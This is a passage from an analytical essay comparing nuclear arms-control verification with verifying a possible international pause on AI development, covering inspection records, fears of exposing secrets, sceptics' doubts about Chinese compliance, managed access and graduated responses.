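Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on tests. The strongest verification system for each kind has had no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that governments are known to have attempted. Under the IAEA's weaker original rules, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without inspectors noticing. The treaty against biological weapons has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the violations of it as notorious.

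This record favours strong inspections, but it is thin. A system that catches only half of violations still has a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. Nobody can count the attempts that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are few of these because countries usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, for deterrence and prestige, but a government with a secret AI project might gain more by keeping quiet.

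Baker also cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to, about 4 per cent of those that promised. That figure is a very rough starting point for q, and it is probably too low for AI because most countries that promised had little reason to want a bomb, while the United States and China both have strong reasons to want better AI.

### Why a government might refuse better detection

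Khrushchev's fear of exposing weakness reflects a general problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the access needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war. Daley applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks. An inspector who checks whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work.

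A government has to subtract the harm that exposed secrets would cause from the value of a pause. In this invented example, C is 100, S is −300 and an open race is worth zero.

| Inspections | Chance of secret work (q) | Value of the pause before exposure | Harm from exposed secrets | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Light | 15% | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Intrusive | 3% | 88 | 100 | −12 |
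| Intrusive, with most secrets protected | 3% | 88 | 30 | 58 |

Intrusive inspections provide much more confidence than light ones, but the government would rather race than accept them unless its secrets were protected. If light inspections did 50 points of harm instead of 15, none of the first three options would be better than racing. Arms control would then be impossible, even though both sides wanted restraint and inspectors knew how to verify it.

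The problem is more severe for some technologies than others. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is easy to see from above and has no civilian use, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a factory full of commercial secrets. A data centre is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, it can be used for permitted or forbidden work, since both can run on the same chips.

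Daley mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. AI helps inspectors detect forbidden training, but it also helps them work out secrets from data that looked harmless. Electricity records, hiring and published papers might together reveal when a company will finish its next model. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more intrusive inspections, which make the first government more worried about spying. Records inspectors keep would add to the fear, because future AI systems may extract more from them than today's can.

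The nuclear cases support parts of this argument. Fear of spying limited inspections in 1963, and officials used the remaining uncertainty to resist a test ban. But the cycle isn't inevitable. The Soviet Union eventually admitted inspectors to its missile bases, and new verification rules helped end the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Daley doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be for AI, and no AI agreement exists yet from which to measure it.

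### Doubting evidence and explaining it away

Officials may not want to believe even good evidence. Critics of Plan A point out that in several of the failures its own forecasters imagine, the monitoring works but people ignore the results. In these scenarios, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders approve a risky step because they are biased towards their own success.

In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Governments may also decline to look for violations. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets its members demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, none had ever done so.

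People who dislike an agreement are tempted to do the opposite and treat every possible form of cheating as proof that verification can't work. In 1959 an American physicist calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An expert panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. The effect was real, but a country using it would have had to dig a huge cavity without anyone noticing. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, for example over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find. Some objections will expose real faults, and others will come from people whom no standard would satisfy.

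The United States and China are also poorly prepared to judge ambiguous evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, the people who know how to evaluate frontier models are mostly not the ones with the authority to act. An alarm could therefore reach a president through officials who can't tell how reliable it is.

### Would China comply?

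Some American critics think these details do not matter because China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce an agreement on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They say China already takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations. They also doubt that other governments would punish a violation. After the First World War, Germany's rivals knew it was breaking the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

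Dodge and Hochberg make a strong point about enforcement, but their evidence on detection is weaker. They describe Soviet and Russian compliance as extremely poor, but Baker found that the United States mostly confirmed compliance with the three missile treaties that had extensive inspections. At least one long series of American accusations, over the 150-kiloton limit, rested on a faulty correction. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors couldn't check how much computing a rival does, but chip counts, traffic limits and replay are meant to do that. Their own policy of denying chips to China needs much of the same chip tracking, although it wouldn't depend on Chinese cooperation.

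A sceptic can still learn from inspections, but slowly. Suppose an official puts the chance of a secret Chinese project at 90 per cent, and inspectors would detect one 40 per cent of the time each year. After five years without a detection, the estimate should fall to 41 per cent. With C at 100 and S at −300, a pause is worthwhile only if the estimate is below 25 per cent, which would take seven years without a detection. An official who starts at 20 per cent could support the pause from the first day. If the sceptic believes that China would fool the inspectors every time, a clean record should not change the estimate.

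Chinese officials have their own suspicions. They could point out that American intelligence agencies also keep secrets from courts and the press, and that the United States can change its policy after any election. An agreement designed only to catch Chinese cheating would not lower China's estimate of q.

### Protecting secrets and agreeing on responses

Arms controllers have dealt with fears of spying mainly through managed access, in which inspectors see enough to check compliance while the host hides the rest. Inspectors under the missile treaties could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Hosts escort inspectors throughout each visit and examine their equipment, and some cameras record without transmitting. The IAEA said it had received no substantiated complaint of a leak from its safeguards since 1970, although this is the agency's own account and covers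 an earlier period.

For AI, the closest equivalent is the isolated facility that re-runs a sample of a data centre's work and releases only a verdict. Daley would require that the inspected country be able to confirm for itself what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. Filterability also can't stop a rival from drawing conclusions from satellites and spies. But in the invented example above, protecting secrets makes intrusive inspections worth having even if it makes them less effective. If q rose from 3 to 10 per cent, the net value would still be 30.

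Governments can reduce arguments about evidence by deciding in advance what counts as a serious breach. The 150-kiloton treaty's "whoops" clause allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Presidents Nixon and Ford had also judged accuracy to within a factor of two good enough, because a few tests over the limit would have gained the Soviet Union little and a long series would have been noticeable. The later accusations show that such a judgement doesn't bind the next president.

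Daley proposes graduated responses, starting with extra inspections and then escalating to measures such as suspending access to markets. The order matters because alarms can be false. If the United States had agreed to leave the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as soon as its estimates of Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, a mistake about geology would have ended the treaty. But the harsher penalties need a deadline, so that a cheating government can't keep disputing findings until it is too late to respond.

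Technical experts could settle some of these questions before diplomats take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing methods that governments later built into the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI needs similar joint testing in much shorter cycles, and suggests starting with unofficial exercises that could show what each method detects, what secrets it exposes and how soon it gives a warning.

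### Where AI differs from nuclear material

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying AI development on large numbers of chips would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have overcome. The preparation includes secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and a modest first system whose powers governments could quickly expand. The comparison concerns secrecy, cost and legal authority, and is less reassuring about what inspectors have to measure.

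Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and any trained expert can weigh a sample or test its composition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors can count chips and operations, but these counts only indicate what a model might be able to do.

The number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall from year to year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, though some critics think the true figure is two to eight times lower. A stolen or secretly trained model is also easier to copy than a bomb, so destroying the data centre that produced it might come too late.

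The largest difference between nuclear arms control and an AI pause may be what a small violation could achieve. During the Cold War, each side already had enough weapons to destroy the other, and the 1971 Senate staff report could dismiss a single small secret test as irrelevant to the strategic balance. Governments could therefore tolerate imperfect detection. If a lead in AI could become permanent, as Daley considers possible, the country that expected to win would have little reason to accept monitoring, and its rival could not dismiss a small secret project.
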